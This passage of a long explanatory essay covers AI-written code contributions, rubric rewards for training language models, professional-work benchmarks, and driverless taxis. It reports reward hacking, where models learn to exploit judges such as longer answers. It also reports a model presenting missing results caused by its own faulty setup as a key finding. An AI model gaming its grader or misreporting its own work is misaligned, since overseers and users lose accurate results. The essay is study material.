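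### Instructions, feedback and real projects

METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems its maintainers found. FrontierCode partly tests this, because its prompts include each project's guidelines on testing and style. Models still failed blockers, so written guidelines alone aren't enough on hard tasks. Neither study shows how a model does after a maintainer explains what is wrong and asks for another attempt.

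Some maintainers report that AI-written contributions have improved markedly. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. Early AI-written fixes treated the symptoms of deeper bugs, but over the past year they have mostly been "in the right ballpark". Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports a similar change at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In 2025 its lead developer said worthless AI-written security reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026 he was receiving more and more good reports, almost all written with AI's help.

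Developers have also come to depend on these tools. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest attempt to measure how much AI speeds up developers had become unreliable, mainly because many refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Epoch AI studied the changes that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' working days. A year earlier the figure was 2%, though that was only two days out of 101. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

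Acceptance rates for agents' pull requests in public projects vary widely. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) gives 85.8% for OpenAI's Codex, 55.5% for Devin and 55.0% for GitHub Copilot. These rates can't be used to rank the agents, because they worked on different tasks and some developers may have corrected the code before submitting it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites closer comparisons. Within the same popular projects, maintainers accepted agents' changes less often than people's. They also accepted changes made with Claude Code less often than other changes by the same developers.

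A rejection often has nothing to do with the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected changes by hand and found visible technical failures in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or abandonment, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

Acceptance isn't proof of quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 AI-written changes that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Eighteen did make it faster, but nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests that the researchers could check, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked. Acceptance is therefore a poor proxy for quality when nobody has time to measure what a change does.

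That time is getting scarcer. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, described by Help Net Security, respondents estimated that about a quarter of submissions were low-quality or AI-generated. Three in four maintainers now use AI to help check submissions. Lamb's project has limited how many pull requests a contributor can have open, after some people submitted more than ten in a day. When he comments on a change, he often gets what looks like an unedited AI reply within minutes. He could have run the model himself, so he now plans to give his attention to people who use the software.

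## Professional work graded by written criteria

Most professional work has no equivalent of a software project's tests. No program can mark a legal memo, a treatment plan or a short story right or wrong, and people read far too slowly to supply the millions of marks that training needs. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real language model use is open-ended work of this kind, such as advice, explanation and creative writing.

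Developers have mostly turned to rubrics. Experts write the criteria for a good answer once, and a language model, called the judge, can then apply them as often as training requires.

Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric consists only of yes-or-no questions. A judge can answer "does the reply mention side effects?" more consistently than it can mark a reply out of ten. But somebody first has to break the judgement down into questions that should each make sense without the others.

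### How HealthBench turns physicians' criteria into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses atomic rubrics to test how well models reply to health questions. To build it, Arora and colleagues had 262 physicians write 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, positive for something a good reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judges which criteria a reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available.

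Take the 86-year-old patient who has fallen twice since her last dose increase. Suppose her daughter finds that her blood pressure is high one evening and asks a chatbot whether she should take an extra tablet. A physician might write four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against an extra tablet unless her doctor agrees | +5 | met | not met |
| Asks whether she gets dizzy when she stands up | +3 | not met | met |
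| Uses plain language | +2 | met | met |
| Gives one target pressure as if it applied to everyone | −4 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | **0.3** | **0.5** |

"Met" in the fourth row means the reply made the mistake, so reply A scores (5 + 2 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.3, and reply B scores (3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5. Reply B scores higher even though it leaves out the only advice that matters that evening.

The physician could fix this by raising the first criterion to +8, which puts A ahead by 0.46 to 0.38. But the new weight would still be fixed, while the importance of the advice depends on the rest of the reply. If a reply advises against the extra tablet but tells the daughter to stop all her mother's medicines, the good advice shouldn't earn most of the marks. Some benchmarks therefore override the sum. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal test in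 which a material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the main score to zero whatever else the work gets right. FrontierCode's "blockers" do the same for code.

Arora and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1's marks with physicians' marks on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. The model agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about GPT-4.1 as a judge, but the comparison didn't cover the thousands of criteria written for single conversations. It also didn't test whether the physicians chose the right criteria.

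Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored well below the best models. This is poor evidence that they give worse advice, since writing to a chatbot's users isn't part of their job. Grading replies against a list of things to mention probably also favours a long reply over a short one that picks out what the patient needs to hear.

### Using the score as a reward

A rubric score can replace the program that marks a mathematics answer, and the training can otherwise work much as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues tried this on medical and scientific questions. Writing a rubric for each question by hand would have been expensive, so they had a language model write them using reference answers.

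They compared the results with training in which the judge gave each answer a single overall mark. Their best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench in relative terms, which would raise a score of 0.25 to about 0.33. This suggests that the criteria helped, beyond the benefit of having a model as a judge. But HealthBench also uses a model to grade answers against rubrics, so a model trained to satisfy rubrics may partly have learned what such tests reward, such as covering more points in each reply.

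In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had drawn from published papers. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals, and approved 84% of the rubrics. So criteria can pass on some of what experts value, even when no expert wrote them. However, the experts judged only the written plans, and nobody carried them out to see which worked.

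### When the score rises and the work does not improve

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit weaknesses in its judge without any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever raised the score, whether or not it also improved the work. At first, the easiest way to gain points is often to write a better answer. Once the model has made the obvious improvements, it may be easier to gain points by writing longer answers or echoing the wording of the criterion, if the judge rewards them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

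Motwani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short fiction, using a fixed rubric to score its stories. Its reward rose steadily to near the maximum. They then had GPT-5.2, a stronger model that took no part in the training, compare the trained model's stories with those of the untrained model. The trained model's win rate, averaged over five runs, soon reached about 55–65% and then stopped improving, although training continued for hundreds more steps.

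The second opinion here came from another model rather than from readers or professional writers, so the experiment shows that two automatic judges diverged. This is a weaker result than showing that the score diverged from expert opinion. An older experiment used human judges. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write summaries that a second model predicted people would like. People liked the results of moderate training, but when the researchers optimised harder, the predicted score kept rising while people's actual preference fell. That score came from a learned model of preferences rather than a rubric, but there is no obvious reason why written criteria would avoid the same effect.

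Motwani and colleagues identify two problems with fixed rubrics. The judge combines many criteria into one number, so the model gets little information about which part of a story earned the points. The rubric also never changes, which gives the model time to find the judge's biases. High scores also weaken the training signal. If every story in a group scores about 0.95, the small remaining differences may reflect little more than inconsistency in the judge.

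### Comparing answers and changing the criteria

Their remedy changes both the judge's task and the criteria. The judge compares two stories at a time and picks the better one on a single criterion, instead of giving marks. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

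Suppose there are five stories in a group and three criteria in use. One story beats three of the other four on the newest criterion, two of them on the first and one on the second. Its reward is

½ × ¾ + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 0.5625.

If the judge always picks a winner, the average reward in the group is exactly 0.5, however good the stories become. The group therefore nearly always contains some above-average stories, which training can reinforce even after a fixed score would have levelled off.

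The judge in this method is a frozen copy of the model before training. Motwani and colleagues argue that the model can still learn from a judge that writes no better than it did, because judging is easier than writing. They tested this by having the untrained model write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs and choose one. More than half the time, GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to one from a single attempt, even when the untrained model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model twice the size.

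People can recognise good writing without being able to define it, which is a form of tacit knowledge. A judge needs a less complete definition of good dialogue to pick the story with the better dialogue than to mark each story's dialogue out of ten. Comparisons can therefore capture some knowledge that the written criteria leave out, though someone still has to choose dialogue as a criterion.

Human evaluators preferred stories from the model trained with the new method to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons. When GPT-5.2 compared stories, the new method beat the untrained model 73.9% of the time, and training with a fixed rubric did so 57.5% of the time. On a second writing benchmark, the new method scored 80.9, the fixed rubric 80.3 and the untrained model 77.0, so the new method was barely better than the fixed rubric. The human evaluation doesn't show which result to believe,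 because it compared the new method with no training rather than with a fixed rubric.

The method also worked outside fiction. It improved on the untrained model by 14.6% on the full HealthBench and by 25.4% on a subset limited to criteria that several physicians had agreed on. It kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas some other methods stall after a few hundred. But the list of criteria is finite, so the rubric becomes fixed again once training reaches the end of the list.

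A cruder remedy is to train against the grader only briefly, as DeepSeek did when it used its preference model for just the last 400 steps of training. Another is for people to keep checking the work, which brings back the labour that rubrics were meant to save.

Some users suspect that released models have learned to please automatic graders. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, and other causes could produce the same behaviour. Telling them apart would require details of the model's training.

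### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Employers care more about whether they could use the work than about its rubric score. Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, has tested this on jobs its own staff do regularly. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, much as an employee would.

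Epoch AI graded the work against rubrics that set out what it would expect of an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. If a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

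Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the criteria may not mean that the work is 65% of the way to being automated, because the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

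Two failures illustrate the difference. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to work from but still produced a cluttered chart with more information than a reader could take in. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

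In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real Epoch AI tasks. None met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists the report under 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

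The finding is a limited measure of automation. It concerns one small research organisation, Epoch AI, which wrote both the tasks and the standard. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it has since partly automated that step in its daily work. If tasks are removed once models can do them, the remaining ones will always make the models look unready. The reports are therefore good evidence that models couldn't replace Epoch AI's staff in late 2026, but a poor guide to how much of the staff's work models could already do.

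### Gains on GDPval and on everyday tasks

OpenAI's own results for the same period look much better. Its benchmark GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, such as a report to a chief of police on buying new rifles. Expert graders then compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which, and judged which was better or whether they were equally good.

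With this method, graders don't write down their criteria, so an expert can prefer one report for a reason that nobody listed, or that the expert couldn't have named beforehand. But a person has to read every piece of work, so the method suits testing better than training.

In the year before the launch, OpenAI's models went from winning roughly 10% of these comparisons to 35%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the professionals. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat them in 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that the model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and that a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 5.3 points higher than its own predecessor. Sol also beat GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, which OpenAI uses to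 test models on difficult everyday tasks, at roughly one-seventh of the cost.

These gains don't contradict Epoch AI's result, because a model can improve by six points and still produce work an employer wouldn't accept. GDPval and Epoch AI also set different kinds of task. In the original GDPval, the prompt contained the brief, the data and the formatting requirements, so somebody had already decided what was relevant. Transformer notes that models seemed weaker in occupations where people have to infer what a client wants but hasn't said. There is also reason for some caution about the November figures, because OpenAI ran the tests itself and GDPval v2 is internal.

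The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index comes closer to the decision an employer makes. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as a paid professional's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Part of the rise may come from the researchers' improvements to the software around the models, and some projects need audio or 3D design skills that a legal or financial task doesn't.

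### Requirements that nobody listed

Partial credit makes work look closer to finished than it is. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 85% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score will be 85%, but it will meet all 20 criteria on only about 4% of tasks. Real failures tend to cluster, which raises the share of tasks that meet every criterion, but results on one benchmark were still similar.

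AA-Briefcase simulates projects that last several weeks, with thousands of scattered emails, messages and meeting transcripts. When Artificial Analysis released the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model reached 50%. Weaker models overlooked whole files or produced unusable documents, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

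The rubric writers had found such details and written them down, so a rubric can include subtle requirements when somebody knows of them. It works well for facts a memo must mention, mistakes a reply must avoid and the rules of a house style. It is less useful for judging how much each requirement matters in a particular case. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart may well have contained nothing irrelevant, but the designer had judged what a reader could do without. A rubric could include "Leaves out unnecessary detail", but the judge would then have to decide which details are unnecessary without any help from the criterion.

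Researchers have tried to extend the lists. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics for what users expect but never state, and others that researchers build from a model's past mistakes. They also cite work by Gupta and colleagues showing that complicated rewards are hard to approximate with fixed rubrics. After the failed pilot experiment, Epoch AI could add a criterion requiring the model to check whether missing answers come from the output limit. This would catch the same mistake next time, but not an experiment that went wrong because two of the models had received different instructions. A careful researcher might notice either fault because the results looked odd, before knowing the cause. The criterion "Investigates surprising results" would cover both, but the judge applying it would need much the same sense of what is surprising as the researcher.

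## Driving on public roads without a driver

Driverless taxis are the clearest case so far of machines making decisions alone among the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs more than 4,000 of them in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At Epoch AI, a person could reject a cluttered chart before any reader saw it, but nobody can check a taxi's decisions first, because it has to brake, give way or change lanes within a fraction of a second. A bad decision takes effect at once, among people who never agreed to take part.

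### What designers intend and what they can specify

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend a system to do, often without spelling it out, and the explicit specification engineers build from. It traces the gap to three causes. City streets are too varied, and change too much, to describe completely. The system itself is complex and has technical limits. The system also takes over functions that used to depend on a person's interpretation, ethical judgement and respect for the law. If a car has a driver ready to take over, its specification can end with "return control to the driver". Without one, the specification has to cover every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

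Even a short requirement can be hard to specify completely. *The importance of intent*, a University of York post by the safety researcher Rob Ashmore, gives the example of a rule that an aircraft's thrust reversers should work only on the ground. Engineers might fit a weight switch to each main wheel strut and require both to register. Because a switch can break, they might also accept one switch plus a spinning wheel. But on a wet runway a wheel may slide instead of spinning, and in a crosswind the aircraft may land on one side first, so it could be on the ground without meeting either condition. This is another example of the qualification problem, even though an aircraft has to deal with far fewer situations than a car.

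When a network learns from data, nobody has to write the conditions down, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem. Engineers no longer have to specify the behaviour in full, but they have to show that what the network learned matches what they intended. For example, a network might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26%, with 67% for a road sign, in the next, even though the two frames look identical to a person.

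### A formula for following distance

Three researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, tried to close part of the gap with mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, began with the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They accepted that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. Their aim was a car that never *causes* one. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, formalises five rules:

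1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't insist on right of way when another driver fails to yield it.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

For the first rule, the model assumes a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

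d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the car behind might accelerate during it. The car behind then brakes by at least b, while the car in front brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the car behind covers 10 metres before it responds, plus 0.4 metres from accelerating. It is then moving at 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

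The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The car behind brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| The car behind takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| The car in front may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The car in front may stop instantly | 68 m |

A car that follows the rule can't hit the one in front, provided the assumptions hold. Before any such crash, there must be a moment when the gap first becomes too small. If the car behind responds at that moment as the rule requires, either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops in time. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with theorem-proving software that the rule is safe for cars travelling in line.

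The proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than B. A higher B makes the rule safer but the driving more timid, and a car that left enough room for everything ahead to stop instantly would disrupt normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. Choosing them involves much of the judgement about what care is reasonable, which mathematics can't supply. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the model's line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

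The safe gap also limits what a car may do without determining what it should do. Even a car that never left the depot would satisfy it. Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane and the way round it crosses a solid line. A human driver looks for clues about whether the van is parked or waiting in a queue, and whether its driver is about to come back. If another car is waiting to pull out of a side street, the human may let it in out of courtesy, or may not if there's a long line of impatient traffic behind. Either choice can keep a safe distance, so the formula gives no reason to prefer one.

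### Learning from human drivers

People make these choices every day, and a car's sensors can record them. A learning system can then copy the drivers, which is called imitation learning. But a small error can put the system in a situation that careful drivers never got into, where it has no example to follow.

Suppose a system makes a wrong choice at one step in 1,000, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. One wrong choice takes it slightly towards the kerb. The recorded drivers were almost never that close to the kerb, so the next choice is more likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, every later choice is wrong. Over 100 steps, or 10 seconds, the system would then make about 5 wrong choices on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered each time. Over 200 steps it would make about 19, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the errors. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell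 of Carnegie Mellon University showed in 2010 that the number of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

More recordings of good driving help little, because they mostly show the same well-centred cars. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a method called DAgger, in which the system drives and an expert labels each situation it reaches with what a good driver would do there. The system trains on these labelled situations along with the original examples, then drives again. After several rounds, the examples include ways to recover from the system's own mistakes.

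Driving mistakes are dangerous on public streets, so developers also create them artificially. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, researchers at Waymo, reported in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that copying 30 million examples of human driving was not enough. They altered recorded drives so that the car started out of position and had to return to its path, and they added penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

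These methods cover only the mistakes that a system has made or that somebody thought to invent. Ashmore points out that data on some rare conditions, such as particular equipment failures, may be difficult or even unethical to collect.

### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with no human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes its taxis have had, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same places.

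| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |

There were 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than expected, a reduction of 95%. Rear-end crashes fell least, but these include crashes in which another driver hit the taxi from behind, which the taxi can do little to prevent.

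The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires from operators of driverless cars. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo excludes motorways from the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

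A company's analysis of its own product needs an independent check. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would usually report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, with only 64 such crashes. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, but the rate in Austin, where there was little data, was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system because companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

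Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that human drivers include distracted people in old cars, so comparing them with Waymo may partly show the value of expensive sensors and automatic braking. This matters to anyone comparing Waymo with a new car with good safety equipment, but less to a pedestrian, who benefits whatever the cause. The article also cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, who argues that aggregate safety figures can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams.

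There is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers on the streets they serve. The evidence is weaker for deaths alone, which are too rare for a separate comparison. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. They calculated that testing for it would take about 30 billion miles, and that the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Waymo's total is less than a hundredth of that distance. Its record also combines many versions of its software, so it wouldn't reveal much about an update that made the cars worse in one rare situation.

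### Mapped streets, stopping and remote advice

Waymo could carry passengers without first solving driving in general. Its taxis have Level 4 automation, which means they do all the driving, but only under certain conditions. IIHS notes that no car yet reaches Level 5, which would mean driving anywhere under any conditions. Waymo's driverless service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, in limited form, Austin in 2024.

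Restricting driverless cars to a mapped area narrows the semantic gap because designers have less to specify. Engineers can record the lanes, signals and crossings in advance and test the cars on those streets. Burton and colleagues describe this kind of restriction as a common remedy, and note that it works by giving up part of the intended function.

A taxi can also slow down or stop when its software can't find an acceptable path, which an aircraft in flight can't do. Stopping is usually safer than guessing, but rules for stopping also need exceptions. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, but a driver who knew that someone was under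 the car would not have moved it.

The cars can also request advice from people in a remote office. An assistant answers a question or suggests what to do, but the car still does the driving. The advice supplies some of the judgement the software lacks, as long as the assistant can see enough of the scene, answers correctly and is free to respond. Both of the following failures involved remote advice.

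### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended, and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo's taxis repeatedly broke this rule, even though, unlike the rules of courtesy, it can be stated in one sentence and appears in every driver's handbook.

An incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 led NHTSA to investigate. The Austin school district then documented 19 more. In one, a Waymo taxi drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). Waymo said it had updated all its cars by 17 November, and filed a formal recall in December.

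NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would drive on before its signals ended. The head of transport for Austin's schools told School Transportation News that the taxis treated a bus like a stop sign. The recall report mentions features designed to keep the taxis from holding up "priority vehicles". If those features contributed, a sensible rule about priority vehicles may have overridden the rule about buses.

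Violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The taxi then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that six vehicles passed the bus in total, including one that went by before the assistant answered. The taxi had stopped correctly and sent the right question, but the assistant's answer made its decision worse.

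Austin asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company's safety chief as confident that its taxis were better around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year, and Waymo's taxis had committed at least two dozen. These counts can't settle the claim because they don't include how many stopped buses each group encountered. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what should make a company suspend service once it has proof that its software is breaking the law. A good overall crash record doesn't resolve that question, since a company could have one while a known fault still endangers children.

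In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in the agency's earlier investigation happened after the update of 17 November 2025, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The incidents after the update show that the company's first assurance was premature, even though the rule was simple and everyone knew which situation to test. They don't prove that the update was useless, because Waymo's mileage was also growing fast.

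### When the traffic lights went out

The recall concerned one type of vehicle, but a power cut can make a whole district unfamiliar to driverless cars at once. When a major power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other cars (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

California drivers must treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop, and Waymo said afterwards that its software was designed to do so. Its taxis got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But they sometimes asked a remote assistant for confirmation before proceeding, and the outage produced so many requests that the assistants fell behind. Some taxis stayed where they were while they waited for a response.

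Some invented numbers illustrate how quickly this can happen. If each of 1,000 taxis needs advice once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds, about four assistants working without a break can handle the requests. If every taxi then reaches a dark junction every three minutes and requests advice each time, the service needs about 167 assistants. A company can't sensibly employ that many people for an event that may happen once in several years.

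Remote advice and stopping therefore both work best when few cars need them at once. One taxi waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but dozens can block the streets that fire engines need. Human drivers also slow down in a blackout, but they can decide for themselves when to go, often after a glance or a wave from another driver. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which reduces the number of requests for remote advice but leaves more of the decisions to the software.

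### How fast to drive past a school

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, into the path of the taxi, which was travelling at 17 mph. She had minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the taxi to the kerb.

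*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's claim that the taxi braked to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that a fully attentive human driver, according to the company's model, would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the taxi's faster reaction probably spared her a worse injury. But the comparison assumes that the human driver would have been travelling at the same speed when the girl appeared. A careful person who saw a line of parents' cars outside a school might already have slowed to 10 mph, because children sometimes run out between cars.

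The fourth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety calls for care where visibility is limited. A safe speed can be calculated once someone has decided how suddenly a child might appear, but assuming the worst near every parked car would bring city traffic to a halt. NHTSA's investigation covers how the driverless taxis are meant to behave in school zones at drop-off time, so the agency may have to judge what speed was reasonable as well as how well the car braked.

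### What people expected in the 2010s

Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, said in 2015 that his eleven-year-old son would be old enough for a licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a fully driverless car in commercial service by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

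Ford's date was about right for the technology, since Waymo was carrying the public without a driver in Phoenix by 2020. Ford itself missed the date and shut down its driverless car venture in 2022. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in 2025, with employees in the cars. Most American teenagers still need a licence to get around alone.

The pessimists' predictions were no more accurate. Hubert Dreyfus and Harry Collins had thought this kind of driving was beyond computers. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues feared that the field would disappoint everyone and collapse, in a "winter of autonomous driving", and they called it naive to try to prove safety by accumulating miles. Several companies did give up, including General Motors, which stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024. But Waymo expanded, and accumulated miles became its main public evidence of safety.

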